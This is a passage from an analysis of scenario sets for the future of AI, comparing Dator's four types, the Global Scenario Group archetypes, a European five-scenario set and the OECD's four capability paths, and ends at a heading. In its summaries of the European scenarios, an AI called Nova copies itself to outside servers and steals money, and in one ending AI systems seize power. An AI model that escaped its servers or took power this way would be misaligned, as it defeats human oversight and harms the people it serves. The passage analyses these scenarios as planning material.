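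A fixed list of types of future is most useful when clients would rather skip one of them. For most of Dator's career, people did not want to consider the collapse of their own organisation or community, and even futurists who used similar types often left collapse out to please them. After the financial crisis of 2008, collapse became almost the new official future for some people. Bezold (2009), in *Jim Dator's Alternative Futures and the Path to IAF's Aspirational Futures*, notes that the images held by experts and the public changed over time, while Dator used the same four types for three decades.

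Dator also claims that all four types are equally probable in the long run. This is hard to accept, because the probabilities would then depend on how he sorted futures into types. With four equally likely types, growth has a 25 per cent chance. If he had counted the two growth futures in his space set as separate types, each of the five types would have a 20 per cent chance, and growth would have 40 per cent in total. A coverage check doesn't depend on this claim, because a type can be worth including even if it is much less likely than the others.

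### The Global Scenario Group and 160 sorted scenarios

Another widely used list comes from the Global Scenario Group, which the Tellus Institute and the Stockholm Environment Institute set up in 1995 to study sustainable development. It has three families with two variants each:

- **Conventional Worlds:** today's main forces shape gradual change. *Market Forces* relies on competitive markets to solve global problems, and *Policy Reform* on strong government action.
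- **Barbarization:** institutions fail and the environment collapses. In *Breakdown* order disappears, while in *Fortress World* the privileged protect themselves from everyone else.
- **Great Transitions:** people adopt new values and a new approach to development, locally in *Eco-Communalism* and globally in the *New Sustainability Paradigm*.

Much of this matches Dator's list. Conventional Worlds are mostly continued growth, Barbarization is collapse, and Great Transitions resemble discipline. Dator's walled cities would fit easily into *Fortress World*. But the group has no family for a world transformed by technology, so checking a set of AI scenarios against its list would not reveal that superintelligence was missing.

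Hunt, Lombardi and colleagues (2012), in *Scenario Archetypes*, tested how well the group's types describe other people's scenarios. They found more than 450 scenarios published between 1997 and 2011 and sorted over 160 of them into the six variants by reading their stories. They built on matches that earlier authors had proposed and added their own. They concluded that the types recur, and that four of the six are distinct enough to use with the public: *Market Forces*, *Policy Reform*, *New Sustainability Paradigm* and *Fortress World*.

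The sorting was very uneven, with more than 30 entries under *Market Forces* and only three under *Breakdown*. One of those three is A2, the climate panel's storyline of a divided world, which Hunt and colleagues also list under *Fortress World*. They list B1, the panel's storyline of global environmental solutions, under both *Policy Reform* and the *New Sustainability Paradigm*. *Technogarden* appears under *Policy Reform* and *Fortress World*, which are nearly opposites, so one of those entries may be a mistake.

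The study is better evidence that most published scenarios can be sorted into the six types than that there are six types. Hunt and colleagues started with the six types, and a researcher who starts with four or eight may be able to fill those as well. The scenarios also weren't all independent, since at least one took its assumptions directly from the Global Scenario Group and so naturally fits the group's type. There may be few breakdown scenarios because few planners think a breakdown is plausible, or because few clients will pay to read about one.

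Text analysis, which Fergnani and Jackson used in a 2019 study of archetypes, can reduce reliance on ready-made categories because a program can group documents by the words they share. A researcher still has to choose the documents and interpret the groups.

### How the European set came about

In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (July 2025) present the five Centre for Future Generations (CFG) scenarios introduced in the first section. They warn that the two axes, speed of progress and concentration of development, are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position is approximate.

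The underlying grid is more detailed. The Centre for Future Generations started with 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes or no answer. Among them are whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, whether anyone can download very powerful models, and whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, agree to restrict AI development. Nine such factors give 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, combinations. The team then used morphological analysis to discard those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It published four rules:

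- If AI does not speed up research this much, there is no US–China arms race over AI.
- If AI does not speed up research this much, the set leaves out futures without a reliable way to keep highly capable AI to its developers' goals, since weaker AI makes this problem less pressing.
- One developer cannot be far ahead while the American lead over China is narrow, unless there is an international agreement.
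- If anyone can download powerful models, large-scale misuse follows. (The published formula for this rule names the opposite pair, apparently by mistake, but the number of combinations it removes is the same.)

These rules leave 210 combinations. They keep 168 of the 256 in which AI speeds up research threefold, but only 42 of the 256 in which it does not.

The rule against a slow arms race is doubtful. Governments have to decide whether to fund a technology before they know how well it will work, so the US and China could each put tens of billions of dollars into AI that then stalls. European officials might want to plan for that future, because they would face the tension of an arms race without the economic growth. The centre bases the misuse rule on relevance to policy. It says that powerful open models without large-scale misuse are plausible, but that futures with misuse are more relevant.

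The team grouped the remaining combinations into about ten clusters. It also calls these archetypes, but by that it means groups of similar combinations within its own grid. Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government then commented on drafts. The arms race scenario at first led only to open conflict, but the team added another ending after experts suggested that the great powers might settle into a long, tense standoff.

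### Sorting the ten endings

The table matches each of the set's ten endings with the closest of Dator's types and gives an alternative where another reader could reasonably disagree.

| Scenario | Ending | What happens | Closest type | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter | Progress stalls, AI shares crash, and AI becomes a cheap everyday tool | growth | – |
| Plateau | Decentralised mayhem | People remove the safeguards from a downloadable model, cyberattacks spread, and governments ban similar releases | growth | collapse |
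| Big AI | The agent economy | AI agents modestly raise growth, and European models compete with American ones | growth | – |
| Big AI | Silicon blackmail | Five American firms dominate AI, and Europe loses services in a dispute over regulation | growth | – |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia | A treaty licenses the most capable AI, and global growth reaches 7 per cent a year | growth | discipline |
| Diplomacy | Unstable pause | The US and China hold back new models from the public but keep developing them, then start to use them in secret facilities | discipline | growth |
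| Arms race | Hot war | China invades Taiwan, and the two powers attack each other's data centres | collapse | – |
| Arms race | Multipolar world | A nuclear standoff leads to a truce on military AI, strict limits on commercial AI, and three rival blocs | discipline | collapse |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution | AI runs the economy, most jobs disappear, and people slow down to decide what they want | transformation | – |
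| Take-off | Loss of control | AI systems seize power and spread to other stars, leaving 220 million humans by 2196 | transformation | collapse |

*Silicon blackmail* is grim, but it still counts as continued growth, because the label describes what a society is organised to do, and people can be miserable while the economy grows. Dator put a world run by corporations, with masses of unemployed people, in the same category. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the online version of the set, says there is no business-as-usual scenario. This is compatible with the table, because growth remains the goal in half of the endings even though AI disrupts work and politics.

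The next table shows how the totals depend on the doubtful cases. The lowest count includes only endings with no alternative type, and the highest includes every ending that could fit the type.

| Type | Closest match | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Collapse | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Discipline | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Transformation | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Discipline is the only type that could be missing altogether. Collapse is included but covered only briefly. *Hot war* ends just after the US warns that it will treat further attacks on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike, so readers see the start of a possible collapse but not what comes after. A health ministry could not use the scenario to test whether hospitals would cope with a year without cloud services or new chips.

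### Limits that do not last

The case for calling discipline absent depends on people's goals in the scenarios that might qualify. In Dator's discipline type, people reorganise society around something other than growth. In *Unstable pause* and *Multipolar world*, governments restrain AI because they fear accidents, terrorists and each other, but they still want to win. The American and Chinese pause never covers research inside the companies, and within about two years both governments allow limited use of the new systems for approved scientific projects. *Licensed utopia* has a real treaty, but its members agree to raise the limit on AI capabilities after the first year.

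In *The cognitive revolution*, people choose to slow down, but only after AI has made them rich and taken over the economy. None of the ten endings has a society that could build much stronger AI but decides early not to and keeps to that decision.

Of the 210 combinations remaining in the grid, 120 include the international agreement to restrict AI, but only one of the ten endings does. These shares are not probabilities, and the centre may have good reasons to consider an agreement unlikely. But a set meant to help policymakers test their plans should probably include more than one future with an agreement, since many policymakers are deciding whether to seek one.

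The team also removed the factor that would most obviously produce such a future, a public backlash in which more than 70 per cent of American, European and Chinese citizens want to stop AI progress completely. It dropped the backlash from the grid because it treated it as a cause of other factors, such as a treaty. This avoids counting the same influence twice, but also means that the scenarios treat public opinion only as a step towards a treaty, not as something that could reshape society by itself.

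The *Diplomacy* scenario partly develops a better example. After an AI system called Nova copies itself to outside servers and steals about $140,000, millions of people start to avoid AI. These "AI-refusers" hold gatherings without technology and support businesses that guarantee human service. The movement influences European politics but doesn't determine either ending.

A writer could add a third ending in which refusers win elections in several countries. Their governments make the limits permanent, keep human teachers and doctors, and accept lower growth. AI companies move to countries outside the agreement. Officials could then ask how they would enforce the limits for decades, what they would do if a foreign system found a cure for cancer, and whether voters would still support the policy once their neighbours were much richer. This ending fits the centre's grid, because the grid defines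 automated AI research as an ability that companies need not use.

Some of the gaps are excusable because Dator usually looks 20 to 50 years ahead, while the main stories here end between 2028 and 2032. Societies rarely adopt new values in a few years, and the aftermath of a collapse may come after the stories end. But in the same period, the set has AI take over most jobs, dozens of countries sign a treaty and machines overthrow governments, so it could also have included an election about limiting AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, described in the first section, is about a deliberate delay, which suggests that limiting AI is not too strange an idea for a scenario.

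### Positions that few people hold

People who discuss the future can also leave gaps. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sorts people's positions by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society and whether they take seriously what slows its effects, such as regulation and the habits of organisations.

Many heads of AI companies take only AI's power seriously, because they expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of their strongest critics expect the same, so they focus on slowing the technology. People on the opposite side treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both AI and the obstacles seriously, and say this position has produced much less work than the others.

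In their example from medicine, an optimist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic replies that clinical trials, which take years, cause more delay than finding drugs. The discussion often stops there, but Kapoor and colleagues want to know how to make trials faster, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet. They argue that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI almost as a separate species. The *Take-off* scenario has this pattern. AI ends up running the world in both of its endings, though the scenario seems balanced because one is happy and the other is not. Someone who doubts that AI will run the world can't use either ending to explore the alternative.

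The European set has no ending in which AI becomes very powerful but institutions take decades to adapt. *Take-off* comes close in late 2028, when practical obstacles are the main limit on AI, but by 2030 AI systems run entire organisations. In *A bright winter* adoption is gradual, but the AI is much weaker. The centre considered the speed of adoption as a factor but dropped it because adoption depends heavily on what AI can do. The UK government's set leaves out a similar future, in which strong AI has few users, for much the same reason.

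Two teams left out similar futures, which supports the argument of Kapoor and colleagues, but their diagram alone is weak evidence. They drew it to introduce STABL, a new research organisation that they place in the thinly filled quadrant, so they have an interest in calling that quadrant neglected. They give no count of papers or organisations in each position. Someone who chose different questions could find a different gap, perhaps among people who think AI will transform society and want a democratic vote on whether to allow it.

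The same position can also fit different scenarios. Of two people who agree that institutions matter, one might expect hospitals to use AI well by 2035, and the other might expect them to buy it and never change how they work. To fill the gap in a scenario set, someone has to turn the position into at least one story with dates, causes and consequences.

### What the types can hide

Half of the ten endings fit two types, so a planner who wants to report full coverage could assign each one to whichever type is otherwise missing. The planner should therefore write down what each type requires before reading the scenarios, and someone else should then sort them without knowing the planner's choices. For example, neither ending listed under discipline in the table would qualify if that type required lasting limits and a goal other than growth. Counting any regulation as discipline would add *Decentralised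 mayhem*, in which governments only ban some downloads.

Filling every type doesn't guarantee good coverage either, because in a set about AI the cause of a future matters as much as its type. A planner could add a collapse caused by an asteroid, and the set would still not cover the loss of AI services that hospitals and banks had come to depend on.

The types also come from particular people and places. Dator's examples of discipline draw on several cultures, including the Hawaiian idea of aloha and the Muslim community, or Ummah. But all four types are easiest to define by whether growth continues, fails, stops being the main goal or gives way to something stranger. People who have never thought of growth as the purpose of society might sort their futures differently. Dator explicitly sets aside "flat" futures, in which life stays essentially the same, and the belief that the future is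 in God's hands. He may be right that flat futures are misleading in a time of rapid change, but people who hold either view still vote, have children and decide whether to use AI.

The Global Scenario Group's list has a similar problem. Its *Market Forces* scenario was originally the reference case, the future to expect if current trends continue. Hunt and colleagues point out that it may suit the US but not every other country.

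A scenario can belong to different types in different places, even when people agree on what the types are. In *Silicon blackmail*, the American economy accelerates while Europe struggles to keep essential digital services running. An official in Washington would classify this as growth, while one in Brussels might call it the start of a collapse. The centre wrote its set mainly around the US, China and Europe, and admits that its expert group may underrepresent some perspectives. Planners in Nairobi or Jakarta would need to sort the ten endings by what happens to their own countries to find out whether the set covers the futures that matter there, but most of the endings contain little information about this.

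## Scenario sets with a middle: the OECD's four paths for AI

Readers may pick one scenario from a set and ignore the rest, even if the set includes every type of future. Planners worry about this most when a set has a best case, a worst case and something in between. *Scenario forecasting*, a chapter of an online textbook from OTexts, describes this as the usual way to present scenarios. For example, a treasury might plan for economic growth of 1, 2 or 3 per cent a year.

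Peter Schwartz, who had led scenario planning at Shell and co-founded the consultancy Global Business Network (GBN), gave the classic warning about sets of three scenarios in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). People who are new to scenarios, he wrote, will take one of the three as the middle or most likely case and treat it as a forecast, losing the benefit of having several.

The treasury's scenarios also differ only in degree. The economy grows in all three, and none includes a banking crisis or a war. Shell's planners called sets like this "first-generation" scenarios. Such scenarios put numbers on an uncertainty everyone already knows about, such as oil prices of $20 and $40 a barrel, and the planners found that this didn't help anyone make decisions.

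### The official future

The middle scenario is often the official future, meaning the one an organisation assumes, often without saying so. In his talk *Scenario Planning for the Long-term*, Schwartz describes an expensive mistake at IBM. In 1980 nine men there forecast that customers would buy 241,683 personal computers over five years, with sales falling after 1983. The real number was 25 million. Because IBM expected a small market, it saw no point in developing its own chip or operating system, and left those businesses to Intel and Bill Gates.

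Schwartz says that organisations worried about uncertainty used to raise and lower such a projection by about 10 per cent. IBM would then have had a worst case of about 218,000 computers and a best case of about 266,000. Actual sales were 94 times the best case. Adding the two outer scenarios would have made the forecast look more careful, but IBM would still have been assuming that hardly anyone would want a second computer.

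Professional scenario planners make this mistake too. Two weeks before the Mexican peso collapsed, GBN presented three scenarios for the country: good, better and best. Schwartz blames a lack of diversity among the people in the room, who he says were just talking to themselves.

### Do readers choose the middle?

PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns in its guidance that an odd number of scenarios may lead users to assume that the middle one is the most probable. Like Schwartz's warning, this is practical advice, and PBL gives no figure for how many users make the mistake.

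Experiments on shopping provide numbers, though only by analogy. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky found that when people chose between two cameras, half picked the more expensive one. When they added a third that cost even more, 57 per cent picked that same camera, which was now in the middle. Psychologists call this the compromise effect.

The effect may not carry over from shoppers to readers of scenarios, because a shopper expresses a preference while a reader is supposed to form a belief. It seems most likely to carry over when an official has to choose one scenario for a budget and defend the choice to a minister. The middle scenario is easy to defend because it is hard to call it alarmist or complacent.

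People also drop the outer cases in population projections. The United Nations publishes low, medium and high variants, and news reports usually give the medium one. The UN builds that variant as its central estimate, so readers are right to treat it as the most likely of the three. Even so, a city that builds schools for the medium variant alone may have too few if birth rates rise.

Companies also reduce ranges to single numbers. The management magazine strategy+business calls planning on the average "an almost irresistible temptation". It reports that Airbus and Boeing published single figures for 20-year growth in air traffic, although their forecasters seem to have considered ranges. This example concerns people who publish forecasts, so it isn't evidence of how readers treat a set of scenarios.

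The European Environment Agency describes research on the effects of scenarios as limited. The evidence is enough to justify an easy precaution, such as changing a scenario's name, but it doesn't show how much harm a middle scenario does.

### Four speeds of progress

In February 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes four scenarios that differ in how fast AI improves.

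| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Longest software task | Total score | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Much the same as in 2025, and needs detailed instructions and checking | 4 hours | 22 | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | A useful assistant for clearly defined tasks | 2 days | 26 | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
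| Progress Continues | Does many professional tasks on a computer with little supervision | 24 days | 33 | Computer chips, which doubled in power about every two years |
| Progress Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at most or all mental tasks | over a month | 43 | DNA sequencing, which became cheaper at an increasing rate |

The third column gives the length of the tasks that AI completes at least half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. A "day" here is 24 hours of work, so 24 days is 576 hours, or more than 14 weeks in a full-time job. The total score sums the OECD's nine indicators of AI capability, from language to robotics. Each runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level, so the highest possible total is 45.

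Hobbs and colleagues reviewed research, used foresight methods such as horizon scanning, and interviewed nine experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the scenarios. The evidence goes up to October 2025.

The OECD paper gives reasons to believe and to doubt each path. One reason to believe *Progress Continues* is an estimate that companies can keep increasing the computing power used for training at the current rate until 2030, which would allow training runs 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's. One reason to doubt it is that the gains from larger models may shrink. *Progress Accelerates* depends largely on whether AI speeds up AI research, and trials of coding assistants have had conflicting results. Developers completed tasks 26 per cent faster in one group of trials, but in another trial experienced developers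 became about 20 per cent slower while believing they had sped up.

They also extrapolated trends. Software tasks that AI could complete half the time were 137 minutes long, and this length had been doubling every seven months. The four paths change that rate:

- **Stalls:** the length doubles once more, then stops growing.
- **Slows:** each doubling takes 30 per cent longer than the one before.
- **Continues:** doublings keep coming every seven months.
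- **Accelerates:** each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

The OECD says the work contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of AI's capabilities and risks that Bengio chairs. Hobbs and colleagues, in turn, thank that report's writing team for its input. If the two publications agree about what could happen by 2030, they should therefore not count as two independent opinions.

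### Four scenarios, two middles

Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities and say that likelihoods are hard to estimate. With four scenarios, there is also no single middle one. But when asked what they expected by 2030, the experts gave answers that matched the two middle scenarios, *Progress Slows* and *Progress Continues*, so readers looking for a forecast will find one in those two.

All the experts also thought that a wide range of outcomes was plausible. Some included a halt in that range and some included superintelligence, while others doubted that AI would reach human level even in several decades. This disagreement is the main reason to keep the outer paths in a plan. If the two middle paths had a 35 per cent chance each and the outer ones 15 per cent each, a ministry that prepared only for *Progress Continues*, one of the two most likely paths, would still have a 65 per cent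 chance of being unprepared.

A ministry might also average the two middle paths, but no one has written a scenario for the result. The arithmetic midpoint between 2 days and 24 days is 13 days. AI progress in these scenarios works by doubling, though, and the midpoint in doublings is only about 7 days.

A set with an even number of scenarios can also become odd if events rule one out. In *Progress Stalls*, AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in 2025, so the advances of 2026 were enough to rule it out. *Progress Continues* is now the middle of the three remaining paths.

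The OECD's paths would suit an experiment on whether a scenario's position in a set affects how often people choose it. One group of officials could read the three slower paths and another the three faster ones, and each official would then choose one to plan for. *Progress Continues* is the fastest path in the first set and the middle one in the second. If the second group chose it more often, its position might be the reason. Officials could also reasonably assume that the middle path was meant to be the most likely, so the experimenters should tell them that the three paths were picked at random.

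### What a single line leaves out

In the OECD's four main paths, none of the nine indicators scores lower on a faster path than on a slower one. The OECD chose this deliberately, by assuming that the relative speeds of progress in different abilities stay roughly as they are. Without that assumption, the indicators could have produced very different scenarios, such as brilliant robots with poor language skills. The paths are also unevenly spaced. *Progress Stalls* and *Progress Slows* are only 4 points apart in total, while *Progress Continues* and *Progress Accelerates* are 10 apart.

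Eight shorter variants add some variety. Two of them have scores between those of *Progress Slows* and *Progress Continues*:

| Variant | Problem solving | Creativity | Self-monitoring | Learning and memory | Handling objects | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Robots | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Digital-Only AI | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither is simply more advanced than the other. An employment ministry would worry about manual workers in the first and office workers in the second. It could learn more from comparing them than from comparing two speeds of AI progress. Readers in a hurry will probably miss these two, because the executive summary describes only the four main paths.

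Sorting the scenarios by pace also leaves out most of politics. Hobbs and colleagues mention regulation, public opinion and the concentration of AI in a few companies, but mainly as influences on how fast AI progresses. As a result, one scenario can cover very different outcomes. Progress might stall because investors pull out, because governments stop it, or because the technology reaches its limits while people go on using it. All three cases have the same capability scores, but a finance minister would face a crash in the first and perhaps steady growth in the last.

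The OECD acknowledges that its set is not exhaustive, and gives the example of AI that improves quickly until 2027 and then stops improving. This path would look like *Progress Continues* for the first year or two. A government that had settled on that scenario by then might hire and build for advances that never came.

### The case for putting scenarios in order

Many of these omissions are reasonable if the set is a starting point for other people's work, and the OECD offers it as "a baseline for analysing future developments". A health ministry and a central bank need different details, but both need to know what AI might be able to do. They can take *Progress Continues* and add their own assumptions about hospitals or interest rates. A baseline that already included a treaty or a stock market crash would be harder to reuse.

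An ordered set is also easy to understand. McKinsey's *The use and abuse of scenarios* recommends scenarios as a way between the false certainty of a single forecast and the confused paralysis that often strikes in troubled times. Four speeds are much less likely to cause paralysis than 15,625 combinations. An official can remember the four speeds after one meeting and ask whether any given policy still works if AI improves faster.

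Some evidence from finance suggests that scenarios of this kind help. INSEAD Knowledge reports a study in which valuing companies under several scenarios made analysts' forecasts more accurate and less optimistic, and gave a better picture of the risks. Because valuations can always be ranked from low to high, this shows that an ordered set can be useful. But the study compared scenarios with single forecasts, so it doesn't show whether scenarios that differ in kind would have worked better still.

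The biggest advantage is that anyone can measure progress and see which path the world is on. The table applies the growth rates above to software tasks, starting from 137 minutes. The first doubling takes seven months on every path.

| Path | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4.6 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Slows | 6.7 hours | 14.5 hours |
| Continues | 7.5 hours | 24.6 hours |
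| Accelerates | 7.9 hours | 36.2 hours |

After one year, an analyst could tell a stall from the other three paths but would have little chance of telling those three apart. After two years, the differences are large. A government could therefore postpone some decisions, such as how many teachers to retrain, and set a date to check which path looks right. This is much harder when the scenarios don't include a measurable quantity.

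Hobbs and colleagues extrapolate only to tasks that take one month, because they don't trust task length as a measure beyond that. Doubling times also vary greatly between tasks, from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for self-driving cars, so the world could be on a fast path in one field and a slow one in another. They also call the 10 per cent acceleration "relatively arbitrary". *Progress Accelerates* would arrive in 2027 with 30 per cent and in 2034 with 3 per cent.

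### Four remedies

The easiest remedy is to use an even number of scenarios. The blog Business901 quotes a scenario-planning book as reporting that Shell tried sets of four, three and two and found that four encouraged divergent thinking. But when four scenarios lie along a line, two of them are still in the middle, as the OECD experts' answers show. A set of two has no middle, but it brings back the good-and-bad pairing that Crawford and Wright wanted to avoid.

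Scenarios that differ in kind take more work to write, but they do much more to keep readers from simply choosing the middle one. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2025) builds four scenarios by combining the pace of AI progress with the development of workers' skills. A future with fast AI progress and badly prepared workers has no obvious place between the others, so a reader who wants a compromise has to think about which factor matters more.

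The UK's Government Office for Science also ordered its scenarios by pace but gave pace less weight. It grouped its five 2026 scenarios under three trajectories, in which progress has slowed, continued or taken off. The middle trajectory includes both *Augmented Growth*, which is cooperative, and *Transformation Economy*, which has mass job losses, so an official who considers only that trajectory still has to prepare for two very different futures. The OECD could do the same by writing two versions of *Progress Continues*, one in which a few companies control AI and one in which many do.

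Neutral names help a little, and the OECD, like Dator, avoided "best" and "worst". But *Progress Continues* sounds like what will happen if nothing unusual occurs. The historical comparisons (*Aircraft*, *Antibiotics*, *Microchips* and *DNA*) would make better names because none of them sounds like the default, though readers would soon work out the order.

The last remedy is to state the official future openly. The Uncertainty Project's *Scenario Planning*, a guide for companies, suggests creating three or four scenarios, one of which is usually the official future. People can then criticise an assumption they might otherwise never have noticed. But the label may give this scenario more authority than the rest, especially if the head of the organisation believes in it.

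It is safer to identify the official future before anyone reads the scenarios. A government could ask each department which of the OECD's paths its current plans depend on. The education ministry might find that its ten-year curriculum depends on *Progress Stalls*, while the defence ministry is buying equipment for *Progress Accelerates*. They would then have to explain to each other why they are preparing for different futures, and neither could settle the disagreement by appealing to the middle of the set.

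## When the implausible happens: AI progress in 2026

Planners screen out implausible scenarios so that readers take the others seriously. But most surprises look implausible beforehand, so screening can remove the futures people most need to prepare for. AI progress in 2026 shows how quickly judgements of plausibility can go out of date.

### The lowest outcome for 2030

The Government Office for Science updated the UK's AI scenarios in June 2026. In the lowest capability outcome it considered plausible for 2030, AI supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". Two of the five scenarios, *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*, are at this level.

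On 16 October, about four months later, a research version of Anthropic's AI model Claude found an algorithm that many computer scientists had assumed could not exist. According to Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model had "no human input" and produced 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) in the process. Researchers then worked with Claude to present the result more clearly. There is also a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

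3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for a set of true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. With n variables there are 2<sup>n</sup> possible choices, so 100 variables allow about 10<sup>30</sup>. Computer scientists knew faster methods than trying them all. But as *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains, the Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst-case time must still grow exponentially, at least as fast as 2<sup>cn</sup> for some fixed c above zero. The new algorithm's exponent grows more slowly than n, so however small c is, the algorithm takes less time than 2<sup>cn</sup> once n is large enough, which makes the hypothesis false.

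Only two months earlier, a research version of Claude had still needed some help to improve a longstanding bound concerning the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to prime numbers. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude was sceptical of its finding at first and reached the full result only after "some encouraging prompts".

The lowest outcome for 2030 is already out of date in mathematics and theoretical computer science, though it may still hold in other fields. A computer can often check answers in these two fields, which makes it much easier to train AI and discard its mistakes. A new drug, by contrast, has to be tested on patients. The Government Office for Science had warned that progress in mathematics and coding might not carry over to tasks that are harder to check, such as designing experiments. The 3-SAT result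 also doesn't show that AI is fully reliable or can keep learning after its release, two other abilities that the lowest outcome covers.

The office misjudged how slow progress could still plausibly be. It had imagined breakthroughs by AI, which appear in its three faster scenarios. It said that the ends of its scales are "not absolute minima or maxima", but this is only a partial defence, because it meant that even the lowest score allows for AI much better than today's.

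A single capability score makes the mistake harder to correct because it can't represent AI that settles famous open problems but still needs supervision to do a company's accounts. For now, the office could add an exception for mathematics to *Slow Burn* and *Open Frontier*. Much of what makes those scenarios useful, such as public opposition to AI in hospitals or a fall in AI share prices, doesn't depend on whether AI can prove theorems.

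### Who underestimated AI

Many forecasters also underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by the public, AI researchers, heads of AI companies, himself, and superforecasters (the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events). The table gives some of his results, from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

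| Question | Who made the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd, more optimistic than most | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd, well above the average | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | reached in April 2026 |
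| Share of work tasks done with AI | most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | over 1,000 AI researchers, median | about 2054 | September 2026 |
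| Large effects on GDP and employment | most forecasters | none yet | none yet |

Superforecasters and the public made the largest errors. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests correcting for this because what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he didn't know whether this would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread small gains on tests. If a model's score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in a year, someone who expects another 2 points each year will predict 10 per cent three years later, but a score that keeps doubling will reach 32 per cent.

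The first of these reasons also limits how much we can conclude from the table. If its seven underestimates were independent forecasts, each equally likely to be too high or too low, there would be a 1 in 128 chance of all seven being too low. But if they all depended on whether the faster trend would continue, they were close to being a single forecast, with an even chance of being too low.

### What this means for people who judge plausibility

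A panel drawn from these groups would probably have rejected a scenario in which AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 2026. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. A panel that dropped every scenario below 10 per cent would have dropped this one even if all its members had agreed with him.

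A majority vote would have had the same result. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A panel would be safer keeping a scenario if a few informed members can explain how it could happen, even when most members doubt that it will.

Changing who sits on the panel may help less. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of its tournament on existential risks, found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on short-run questions, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. On AI, Todd found the experts more accurate than superforecasters, which is a reason to include some. Company leaders were more accurate still, but they have money at stake, so a panel should at least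 apply Todd's correction to their dates.

Not every extreme future is now likely. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue but overestimated the overall pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 per cent of the expected pace, and later raised this to about 75 per cent. At the higher rate, progress that the scenario fits into 12 months takes 16. The carbon-intensive futures missing from the climate panel's set also came to look less plausible, because later research found vast coal use much less likely than many modellers had assumed.

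Planners can overcorrect by dropping slow futures. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the Government Office for Science's scenarios, it assumed high capability and used only the three faster ones. Those three also score 4 or 5 for adoption, whereas in *Slow Burn* public opposition and legal worries limit the use of AI in places such as hospitals. The events of 2026 make assuming high capability look sensible, but AI that can prove theorems doesn't remove those obstacles, and the department still needs to know what happens to its plans if they last.

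### The case for strict screening

One absurd scenario can discredit a whole set. Suppose a transport minister receives five scenarios for 2030, and in one of them everybody has uploaded their mind to a computer and stopped using trains. The minister may stop reading before reaching the one in which a cyberattack shuts down the signals for a month. The people who wrote the scenarios will also find it harder to get their next set taken seriously.

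Attention is limited even when every warning is sensible. Richard Clarke, who coordinated US counterterrorism policy before the attacks of 11 September 2001, told the 9/11 Commission he thought a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many. The government was receiving tens of thousands of terrorism warnings, probably hundreds of thousands, and adding more would have made the important one harder to find.

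Planners who drop the requirement of plausibility have no clear limit on which scenarios to consider. If a scenario only has to be possible, a set about AI could include a solar storm that destroys every data centre, a religion that forbids computers, or first contact with aliens, all of which would change the future of AI enormously. If there is room for only five scenarios, the most persistent planner will probably decide which ones to include. A plausibility test may be wrong, but it at least requires people to give reasons that others can dispute.

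### The case for letting surprises in

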